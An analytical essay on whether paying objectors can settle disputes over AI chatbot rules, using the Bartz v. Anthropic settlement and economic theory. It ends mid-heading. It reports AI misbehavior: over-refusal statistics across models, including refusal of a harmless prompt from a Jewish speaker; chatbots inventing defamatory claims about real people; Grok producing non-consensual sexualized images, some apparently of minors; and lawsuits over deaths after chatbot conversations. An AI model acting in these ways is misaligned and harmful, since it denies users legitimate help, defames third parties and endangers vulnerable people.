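# Disputes over AI model behavior in which there is no one to compensate

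## What does payment achieve in a dispute over AI, and what does it require?

The companies that build AI models decide how their models behave, and many people disagree with their decisions. Some want chatbots to refuse fewer requests, and others want them to refuse more. People also argue about how a model should handle political questions and whether it should write sexual material for adults who ask for it.

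Paying people who object can narrow a dispute. A factory owner who wants to run machines at night can offer the neighbors money for their lost sleep. Those who accept stop objecting, at least in any way the owner has to deal with. If one neighbor refuses every sum, something other than sleep is probably at stake, and the remaining dispute is smaller and easier to describe. It is much less clear whether this works for the behavior of AI models, because millions of people are affected and many objectors do not claim that anyone has harmed them. It has worked to some extent in copyright, where an AI company has paid a very large group of people over one grievance.

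### The Bartz settlement

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for using pirated copies of their books to train Claude. The case became a class action for the owners of books that Anthropic had downloaded from two online pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. The parties signed a term sheet in August 2025, and a federal judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 a work before costs and lawyers' fees. That is four times the $750 that courts most often award in copyright cases.

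Payment in the Anthropic copyright settlement is slow. Anthropic is paying in installments through September 2027, so claimants receive roughly 70 percent first and the rest later (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic*). The administrator said it expected to send the first round in the week of November 23, 2026 (official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement). Two law firms have appealed, but they want a share of the lawyers' fees (Berg, 2026, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*).

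It matters what the $1.5 billion was for, because the authors had won on piracy and lost on training before settlement talks began. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, who had the case first, held that training a model on books was fair use, the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission, but that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books to a "central library". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), Anthropic had also bought millions of print books, stripped off the bindings and scanned the pages for training, which Alsup found to be fair use too.

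The settlement followed the same line. Owners of the listed works gave up their claims over past "inputs", meaning the pirating and copying of their books up to the point where a model produces any output. This covers past training, though claims over training had little value left after Alsup's ruling. The owners kept any claims over what Claude has written and over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025. Anthropic also stated in the agreement that no part of either pirate collection had been in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. If that is true, the company paid $1.5 billion for getting and keeping the books, and nothing for training a commercially released model on them.

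The settlement did not resolve whether it is right to train on an author's book without asking. Because the parties made a deal, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling in this case, and one district judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Both sides kept their opinions after the judge approved the settlement. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said that the fair-use ruling "remains the law today", according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, while Bartz posted about "Big AI's breathtaking theft".

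### Interest and principle

From here on, an interest is what a person stands to gain or lose for themselves, such as income, safety, access or reputation. A principle is a belief about what is right or good that a person holds whether or not they gain by it. Most authors who are angry at AI companies presumably have some of both, and other people may find the two hard to tell apart.

An offer of money should distinguish a complaint about lost income from an objection on principle. If my complaint is that you cost me income, some sum would settle it, but if I would refuse any sum, I am objecting on principle. Money in this role is usually called a side payment, meaning money or another benefit given to a party so that it will accept an outcome it would otherwise oppose. In Bartz, that outcome was the end of the lawsuit.

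By April 16, 2026, rights holders had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 percent of the list. Only 350 valid requests to opt out arrived on time, covering 1,802 works, or under 0.4 percent. Another 54 filings objected to the settlement or commented on it, and these are more interesting than the totals because people had to give reasons. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sorted them by complaint. It listed about thirty names under requests to widen the class or add works to the list, so those filers were bothered that the money was going to other people. It listed twenty under the complaint that the sum was too low. A smaller group asked for things other than money. One objector wanted Anthropic's models deleted, and another wanted an end to training on scanned books.

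Those last two look like the people of principle whom the method is supposed to reveal, but both are also on the court's list of people who called the payment too low. These views are consistent, since a person can think that a practice should stop and also that the compensation for it is too low. The division between interest and principle that payment is meant to reveal will therefore often fall within one person, and counting people will miss it.

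Another problem with counting refusals is that people also refuse offers in order to bargain. Some of those who opted out were betting that they could recover significantly more on their own, the Los Angeles Times reported, and some have separate lawsuits against Anthropic under way. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 a work, so someone may turn down $3,000 in the hope of a sum closer to that rather than on principle. Telling these people from principled objectors would require raising the offer repeatedly to see who still refused, but the class in Bartz got only one offer.

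Acceptance is also weak evidence, because class actions give people little reason to refuse. A rights holder who did nothing lost the claim and received no money, while one who opted out kept the claim but had to pursue it separately, which for most people means finding a lawyer. An author who thinks training on books is wrong might still take the check because the rent is overdue and refusing would not stop any training. Bartz herself took the settlement and still calls the conduct theft. Some 40,000 listed works had neither a claim nor an opt-out by the April count, and their owners may have been indifferent, disgusted, dead or unaware of the notice. The percentages also count works rather than people, and publishers could claim as well as authors.

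The payment removed only one complaint, about unpaid damages for those downloads, for nearly everyone who had it. I would therefore not read the 91.3 percent as a measure of how many authors accept AI training. An author who cashes the check and still criticizes Anthropic must now be objecting to something else or to the size of the check, and listeners can ask which.

The economist Albert Hirschman put the contrast more generally in *Social Conflicts as Pillars of Democratic Market Society* (Hirschman, 2013; first published in 1994), an essay that praised bargaining and conflict as ways for a society to experiment and find compromises. He distinguished divisible conflicts, which are over getting more or less of something, from indivisible ones, which are either-or. Conflicts over wages and taxes are typically divisible, while those over religion, language or abortion tend to be indivisible.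 He thought a society lives more easily with divisible conflicts because the parties can meet somewhere in between and nobody mistakes the result for a final answer. A union and an employer who will bargain again in two years get practice at compromise, and neither has to treat this round as the last. An either-or conflict may have no halfway point, and the losing side may see its defeat as permanent.

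The value of a pirated book is clearly a matter of degree. Whether a company may train on books without permission is also partly negotiable, although it sounds like a yes-or-no question. Two of the objectors in Bartz asked for licensing schemes, which would make permission a matter of price. Another wanted the models deleted, not a higher payment. The same practice can therefore be divisible for one opponent and indivisible for another, and we can't tell which from the subject of the dispute alone.

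People also disagree about what politics is for. In *The Market and the Forum*, the philosopher Jon Elster (1986) describes a family of theories in which politics aims for the best compromise between private interests that are given in advance and irreducibly opposed. He contrasts these theories with two views that begin by denying that political behavior is private. Side payments fit the first group, which treats politics as dividing up what people already want. Someone who came to argue about what everyone ought to do may think an offer of money doesn't address their argument.

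### What a bargain needs

The standard account of why payment can settle disputes comes from the economist Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In his main example, a cattle-raiser's steers wander onto a neighboring farmer's land and trample the crops. Suppose the herd has two steers, and a third would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser must pay for damage, he adds the steer only when it is worth more than $3 to him. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the steer away. Adding it then means giving up that $3, so he still adds it only when it is worth more than $3 to him. The herd ends up the same size under either rule, and the law affects only who pays whom. This holds if bargaining is free, and Coase insisted that it never is. People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, haggle, draw up a contract and check that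 the other side keeps it. When all this costs more than the bargain is worth, no one bargains, and the original legal rule determines the outcome.

Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), distinguished three ways the law protects an entitlement. Under a property rule, nobody may take the thing without the holder's consent, at the holder's price. Under a liability rule, someone may take it if they pay a value set by a court or another public body. Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell it even to a willing buyer. Liability rules are useful when there are too many holders to bargain with individually, or when a few would hold out for the highest price they could get. Copyright normally works as a property rule, since an author can refuse permission. By the time of the Bartz settlement, the copying had already happened,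 and the authors were left with something closer to a liability rule, with a range of damages fixed by statute and a sum approved by a judge. Alsup's ruling left them with no entitlement against training on lawfully bought books. In Coase's world without transaction costs, they could still have pooled their money and paid Anthropic to stop, but it is hard to imagine this happening in practice.

The reasoning in these two papers implies about five conditions that a dispute must meet before payment can end it, though neither paper sets them out as a list.

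1. There is an identifiable holder, someone to whom the payer can send the money. In Bartz this took real work. The administrator drew on authors' organizations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial data to send notices to 594,945 potential claimants, and for 506,194 of them the notice did not come back as undeliverable. The estimated cost of administration as a whole was $15 million. Even then the holder was sometimes in doubt. Vigdor, in *Authors wrangle with publishers over $1.9 billion Anthropic AI settlement* (the headline is in Singapore dollars), described authors who accused their publishers of squeezing them out of part of the payout. Administration works out at about $31 a work, which is cheap next to $3,000. It would be absurd next to a diffuse stake of a dollar or two, a loss spread so thinly that no one has reason to claim it.

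2. The holder has a recognized entitlement. Being on the wrong end of the copying was not enough. The class took in only books with a standard identifying number and a US copyright registration made within certain time limits. That is why, as Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* explained, fewer than 500,000 works qualified when the pirate databases held seven million. The owners of the rest kept whatever claims they had, but they got nothing from this fund. An impersonal objection, that a practice is wrong although it wrongs nobody in particular, does not even get as far as the registration office.

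3. Somebody can put a value on the loss. No author had to prove how many sales a pirated copy had cost, because Congress had supplied a range. The class notice gave it as $200 to $150,000 a work, which is so wide that it settles very little by itself, but it gave the lawyers numbers to argue about. Some losses have no such schedule, and it is a further question whether money could make them good.

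4. The payer gains enough from a settlement to fund it. At $150,000 apiece, the works on the list would have cost Anthropic about $72 billion. The chance of a verdict anywhere near that made $1.5 billion a sensible purchase. A company facing critics who cannot sue has much less to buy, though it may still care about its reputation or its customers.

5. Acceptance ends the claim. Both sides in Bartz "irrevocably released" each other from the claims that the deal covered, and the court dismissed the case for good. It guarded that finality with some care. When an entertainment lawyer asked to opt out on June 30, 2026, months after the deadline, the judge refused, partly because letting him go would have undermined it.

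A compensable party is an identifiable person or body with a recognized claim, a loss that someone can value, and the power to accept payment and end the claim. The authors on the Bartz list qualified, largely because the law had established who owned each book and set a range of damages for each infringement before Anthropic downloaded anything.

The last requirement is easy to underrate. An author who settles gives up a claim over one book, so the dispute shrinks by one claim even if other authors hold out. Suppose instead that a thousand people object to a model writing sexual fiction for strangers, and the company pays one of them $3,000 to drop the matter. The other 999 still have the same objection, and the payment gives each of them a reason to hold out for more.

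## Who gains and who loses from a model's rules on refusals, politics and sexual content?

The Bartz settlement started from a list of 482,460 books, each with an owner. Nobody could draw up a similar list of the people with a stake in a chatbot's rules. They include users, strangers whom a user might harm, government buyers, parents, and people who have never used the product but dislike what it does for others. These groups care for different reasons, and each fails a different condition for payment.

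### Refusals

A refusal policy determines which requests a model declines, answers in part or answers in full. A policy that is too strict keeps users from getting help with harmless requests, while one that is too loose mostly harms people outside the conversation, such as someone whose computer a user breaks into with the model's help.

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program.

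In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both over-refusal and unsafe answers in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They collected more than 7.1 million answers to prompts from four test sets. Two of the larger models also classified each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. The figures below are for OR-Bench, a test set whose harmless prompts look dangerous.

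| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). Airavata did badly by both users and strangers, and Qwen did well by both. A side payment makes most sense when one group's gain is another group's loss. Strangers might compensate users, for example, if every wrongly refused question made strangers a little safer. The developer of a model like Airavata should train it better before anyone considers payments.

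A comparison between models doesn't show that a single developer can avoid the trade-off between refusing malicious requests and answering legitimate ones. Anthropic found that, on cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate requests more often.

The percentages in the table also don't measure how often models refuse everyday questions. On BOLD, a set of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B refused 2.80 percent. The models in the table are small and fairly old, and larger commercial models can be much stricter in particular fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless prompts 91.7 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.7 percent. There were only twelve such prompts, each run five times, so the exact figures are not very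 reliable. Still, Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.6 percent of the whole set, including the prompts outside the harmless group.

Anthropic's Fable models have safeguards that pass queries on some topics, such as biology, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says these safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests but trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Most users never ask about biology and may never notice the safeguards, but a microbiologist may run into them every day.

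The company could find the users it has wrongly refused, since it has their accounts, but users generally have no recognized right to an answer from a chatbot. A subscriber who gets too many refusals can cancel but can't claim compensation. The loss is also hard to value. For most people it is a minute spent rewording the question or trying another product. It changes from one version of a model to the next, so an amount that was fair for one version could be wrong for its successor. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which had models answer in the persona of people from various social groups, found that newer Llama and Qwen models wrongly refused less often than older ones, while newer Gemma models refused more often.

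Some users lose more than time. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama-3-8B refused a harmless prompt from a speaker who was proud to be Jewish, on the ground that its answer might seem discriminatory. A later model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.32 percent of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people in one of the test sets. A person who gets such a reply loses a few seconds and may also reasonably feel insulted, which a refund wouldn't do much to fix.

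The people whom refusals protect are harder to compensate because no one knows who they are. If a model helps someone write malware, the victim could be any company with a badly maintained server, so the developer can't know whose consent to buy before the attack. Afterwards, a victim may be able to sue over that attack, but not over the policy as a whole.

The developer therefore decides for both groups, and it can treat users differently without paying any of them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra restrictions in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos could help the specialists who lose most from refusals, if they can get access to it.

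### Political answers

A user who asks about immigration and gets a slanted answer is worse off, but people who never asked may care more. A campaigner wants to know what answers everybody else gets, particularly if chatbots can change opinions. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes controls that let ChatGPT users adjust tone and style. Those might satisfy a user who finds the answers preachy, but the campaigner would still be unhappy with the answers other people get.

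The US federal government has turned its complaint into a contractual claim. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and it must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms, fails to fix the problem and loses the contract, it pays the cost of taking the system out of use.

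That December, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set out the details in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must collect documents such as the vendor's acceptable use policy and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. They should also make the relevant terms material to payment, so that a vendor who refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

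The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, went further in a draft clause of March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", giving the buyer a large say over the refusal policy. After industry criticism, GSA rewrote the clause twice. The version of September 28, 2026, which takes effect on October 19, requires vendors only to make reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

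According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final clause requires a vendor whose contract the government ends for cause to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25 percent of the affected order. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The Defense Department has kept closer to the original principles, and its vendors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

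A federal agency is therefore close to being a compensable party, because it is an identifiable customer with a contract that limits what the vendor can owe. But the executive order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, so it gives no claim to a citizen who finds ChatGPT too left-wing, or to one who thinks the order is itself an attempt to push models to the right.

Even the agency might struggle to prove a breach. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said in an interview that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" (quoted in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording still gave officials some room to coerce a vendor, though less than earlier drafts had.

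AI companies have tried to measure political bias themselves. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ran from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

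- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hadn't asked for that
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than OpenAI's earlier models. In all the model families, strongly charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that under 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. At that rate a typical user would rarely see a biased answer, but a campaigner would probably look at the total, which could be up to 100,000 in every billion answers.

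A month later, Anthropic published a different test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Researchers gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair approaching the same topic from opposing political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The top four are too close to rank. GPT-5 ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

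Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to grade rival models, which is a natural reason for distrust. To check the grades, it had GPT-5 grade a sample, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude 92 percent of the time on even-handedness. Human graders reached only 85 percent agreement in a similar exercise. Some of the remaining disagreement between the models was about what counts as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude put more weight than GPT-5 on whether the two answers being compared had similar substance and presentation.

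In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. Not every user benefits. If people ask for a persuasive essay in favor of gun control and get one with three paragraphs of counterarguments, some will find this fair, and others will find it a nuisance and suspect that the model is biased against gun control. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero for bias under its strict rubric.

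Compensating someone for a loss requires valuing it, which requires knowing what they would have had otherwise. In Bartz this was easy, since the alternative to pirating a book was not pirating it. With political questions, people disagree about what a neutral answer would have been, and therefore about which side the actual answer has hurt. If the company paid conservatives for a slant that liberals don't think exists, liberals would presumably object.

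A company may be able to settle part of the dispute without compensating anyone, by making changes that both Republicans and Democrats prefer. Harrison (2025) described a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both groups perceived a left-leaning slant in how language models discuss contentious topics. Many models could be prompted to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

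### Sexual content

Suppose a company makes sexual fiction an opt-in setting, off by default, that adults who have proved their age can switch on for their own use. OpenAI planned an adult mode for ChatGPT and then shelved it. Such a setting affects at least four groups.

- **Adults who want it.** They would gain entertainment, or help with a romance novel, or a frank conversation that other products won't have. If the company says no, they are in the same position as the microbiologist, in that the company can find them but owes them nothing. Their loss is the difference between this product and the next best one, which may be small. Some may also dislike handing over an identity document to prove their age.

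- **Minors.** They bear the risk that the age check fails. A child who came to harm might be identifiable, and a court might put a value on the harm. But children generally cannot sign away their own claims, and few people would want a parent to accept $200 in exchange for the risk. Calabresi and Melamed's rule of inalienability fits this case, since the objection is to the sale itself.

- **People who fear dependence.** Some fear it for themselves, and others fear it for a spouse or for lonely people in general. The harm would build up slowly among all the other things going on in someone's life, so it would be hard to say how much of it came from the chatbot. A person who worries about their own habits can leave the setting off today, but the switch will still be there on a bad night.

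- **People who think such material is wrong in itself.** Their reasons may be religious, or they may think that producing it on demand degrades sex. They would object even if the age check never failed and no user became dependent. They have no loss to value and no entitlement that the company has infringed.

The four groups above disagree about fiction that an adult chooses to read. People whose likeness appears in sexual images without their consent are a separate case, because they are identifiable victims of someone else's actions, and some have sued.

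Safeguards would satisfy some of these people but not others. A better age check reduces the risk to minors, and a limit on hours of use might help with dependence, but neither addresses the view that the material is wrong. Anthropic's published default for Claude is to decline only when helping "would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and a request that is merely uncomfortable doesn't qualify. A company that applied this standard to sexual fiction would have to take the risk to minors seriously and could debate whether dependence qualifies. It would have no reason under that standard to count the moral objections, although it might still ban the material to protect its brand.

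### Diffuse stakes and impersonal objections

Neither the microbiologist nor the moral objector qualifies for payment, but for different reasons. Users who get wrongful refusals have a diffuse stake. There are too many of them to pay, and most have too little at stake, though a few, like the microbiologist, have more. Someone who makes an impersonal objection does not claim that the practice wrongs anyone in particular, so there is no one to compensate.

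Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refusal policy wastes 50 cents' worth of time a year for each of 100 million users. Together they lose $50 million a year, which would be a substantial sum in a lawsuit. But none of them would sue or negotiate, because doing either would cost more than 50 cents. Administering the Bartz settlement cost about $31 per work. At $31 per user, distributing the $50 million would cost $3.1 billion.

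Suppose a million other people think the same company is wrong to offer sexual fiction, though neither they nor anyone they know uses it. An accountant adding up what the company's policies cost people would enter $50 million for the users and nothing for the objectors, however strongly they feel. The objectors' entry is zero because they haven't claimed to have lost anything, not because their loss is too small to count.

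The two complaints also have different remedies. If the company finds a cheap way to credit every account with 50 cents, it can repay the users, and it can prevent further losses by retraining the model to stop refusing harmless questions. Neither step would affect the objectors. A good argument might persuade an objector that the fiction is acceptable, but no argument would give the users back their time. Another 100 million users would bring the total loss to $100 million, while another million objectors would add nothing to it, though they would make the objection more popular and perhaps politically stronger.

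Actual complaints often mix small, widely shared losses with individual grievances, as do two of the three examples that open the 2025 executive order. In one, an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, which was a small loss for each of the many users who wanted an accurate picture. In the other, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A white user could call this discrimination against himself, which is closer to an individual grievance.

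In the third example, a model answered that a user should not "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The question was hypothetical, and the answer left the user no worse off. Many people still find it appalling, and it would be odd to offer them money as compensation. Some might reply that they fear what a system with such priorities would do if it controlled something important. That is a fear of harm, which better engineering could in principle remove.

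People also have a reason to describe impersonal objections as harms, because companies and courts are more likely to listen to claims of harm. Someone who thinks sexual chatbots are degrading may say, and may well believe, that they coarsen society, which would be a loss to everybody, including him. One could test how much the coarsening matters to him by asking whether he would drop the objection if good evidence showed that there was none. If he wouldn't, there is no loss of the kind he named to compensate him for.

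## Which of these disputes have someone to pay, and can the law create one?

Some people have complaints against AI companies that money could resolve. A chatbot accused them of a crime, an image tool altered a photograph to make them appear naked, or their child died after long conversations with a chatbot. Dozens of these people have sued. Paying them would compensate their losses, but it would not settle most of the argument over refusals, politics and sexual content.

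### False statements about real people

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled that August. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Meta also hired him to advise on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot. Neither side has published a sum.

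The job advising on political bias is the odd part of this settlement. Starbuck's legal complaint concerned a false statement about him, which a payment and a correction would have resolved. Political bias affects everyone who reads the chatbot's answers, including people who think it already leans right. Those readers had no claim to bring and no part in the negotiation. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Starbuck's advice changed the model, but if it did, two parties to a defamation suit altered political answers for millions of other people.

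Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 for $15 million over 22 statements, all from August to October of that year. Google nonetheless told reporters that his claims mostly concerned errors that it had addressed in 2023 in Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini chatbot, PPC Land reported. The statements include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

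In July 2026 the Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) let *Starbuck v. Google LLC* go ahead. At this stage a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so she took Starbuck's allegations as true. One of them is that falsehoods about him reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's own chatbot. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams left that objection for later. She did the same with his claim that Google had deliberately built in a bias against its executives' political opponents, which also came from the chatbot.

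As a public figure, Starbuck will have to prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His best evidence may be two notices he sent to Google's legal department before the first of the 22 statements appeared. In a similar case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence. That evidence showed that OpenAI had warned users about errors and that a reasonable reader wouldn't have believed the answer in question. Defamation injures someone by changing what other people think of them, so a warning label can weaken the claim.

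Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, has a loss that an accountant could estimate. Customers canceled contracts in late 2024 because they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reported that the government had never sued Wolf River, and that its executives tried Google's correction tools without success before going to court. The company says the false statements cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars in contracts, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025). It also wants Google to remove the statements.

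Plaintiffs filed at least six AI defamation suits in the United States in the two years to mid-2025, by PPC Land's count. As of autumn 2025, no US court had awarded damages in such a suit. In 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for AI-generated search summaries that linked two publishers to fraud. ASIS International reported that Google had failed to correct the summaries after a formal demand. The ruling appears to be the first to hold Google directly responsible for such a summary, according to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, which would mean that Wolf River had not yet won a similar ruling. Google plans to appeal and says the case is about narrow, specific errors.

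Google has an interest in describing the claims this way, but the description fits most of them. Google could pay every plaintiff and correct every error about them without changing what Gemini refuses or how it discusses immigration.

### Sexual images made without consent

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. In December 2025 xAI opened Grok's image generation to all X users, and many told it to undress people in photographs that others had posted. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

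In mid-January 2026 xAI announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures on X to show real people in revealing clothing. Business Standard's *Mother of one of Elon Musk's children sues xAI over explicit images* (2026) reports that by then xAI had faced weeks of public criticism and investigations in several countries, and that Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. The mother in that headline, the writer Ashley St. Clair, sued just after the announcement, so her suit can't have caused the change, although the prospect of suits like hers may have.

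St. Clair says that Grok kept producing degrading images of her after she publicly told it that she did not consent. She wants compensation for emotional distress and loss of privacy (Delouya, 2026, *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*). She also asked for an order to stop the images. xAI sued her in turn for bringing the case in New York, which it says breaks its terms of service. On October 20, 2026, a Texas judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*).

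A proposed class action in California has involved a similar dispute over where the case should be heard. According to Hendrix (2026), the lead plaintiff, a South Carolina woman, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X and found the next day that Grok had put her in a revealing bikini. xAI argued that she and two other plaintiffs had clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms, which require lawsuits to be filed in Texas. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reported that the fourth plaintiff is not alleged to be an X user. She says a relative used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor. In late September a federal judge declined to pause or move the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither the class action nor St. Clair's suit has produced a known payment.

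These plaintiffs come close to being people a defendant could compensate. Each can be identified, can describe what happened to them, and could sign a release. A jury would have more trouble valuing humiliation than a canceled solar contract, but juries do put figures on distress. A settlement would still do nothing for someone who thinks chatbots should not produce sexual material at all, and many of these plaintiffs might not object to an adult reading erotic fiction.

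### Deaths after conversations with a chatbot

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward. In November 2025, while the case was pending, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The parties settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

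Lawyers disagree about what the Garcia ruling decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reads it as finding that the chatbot was a product, because the complaint concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open when the case settled. The answer matters to other families because product liability law is stricter with manufacturers than ordinary negligence law and generally doesn't apply to services. The settlement meant that no higher court would resolve the question in that case.

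The same question is now central to the suits against OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. They make seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, including wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted that OpenAI published a post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve. The company introduced parental controls a month later. It denies liability. In its answer, covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before he used it.

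In February 2026 a California court coordinated the Raines' case with eleven others. Five of the first eight cases were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December 1 there were 33 cases and OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Raines' case had not reached a verdict or settlement.

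Several of these families want new rules as well as money. The Raines asked for an order to prevent anything similar from happening again, according to Malik's *ChatGPT Maker OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman Sued Over Teen Suicide*. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Mathias's parents want restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies its safety. OpenAI can offer the Habibs a cash settlement, and they may accept it, but a demand about other people's children isn't theirs to sell. If they dropped it, other parents could still make it.

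People who fear becoming dependent on a chatbot have a weaker case than these families. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because state law required a physical injury for product liability. A chatbot user in New York who had lost only time might face the same obstacle.

### Giving users a claim over politics

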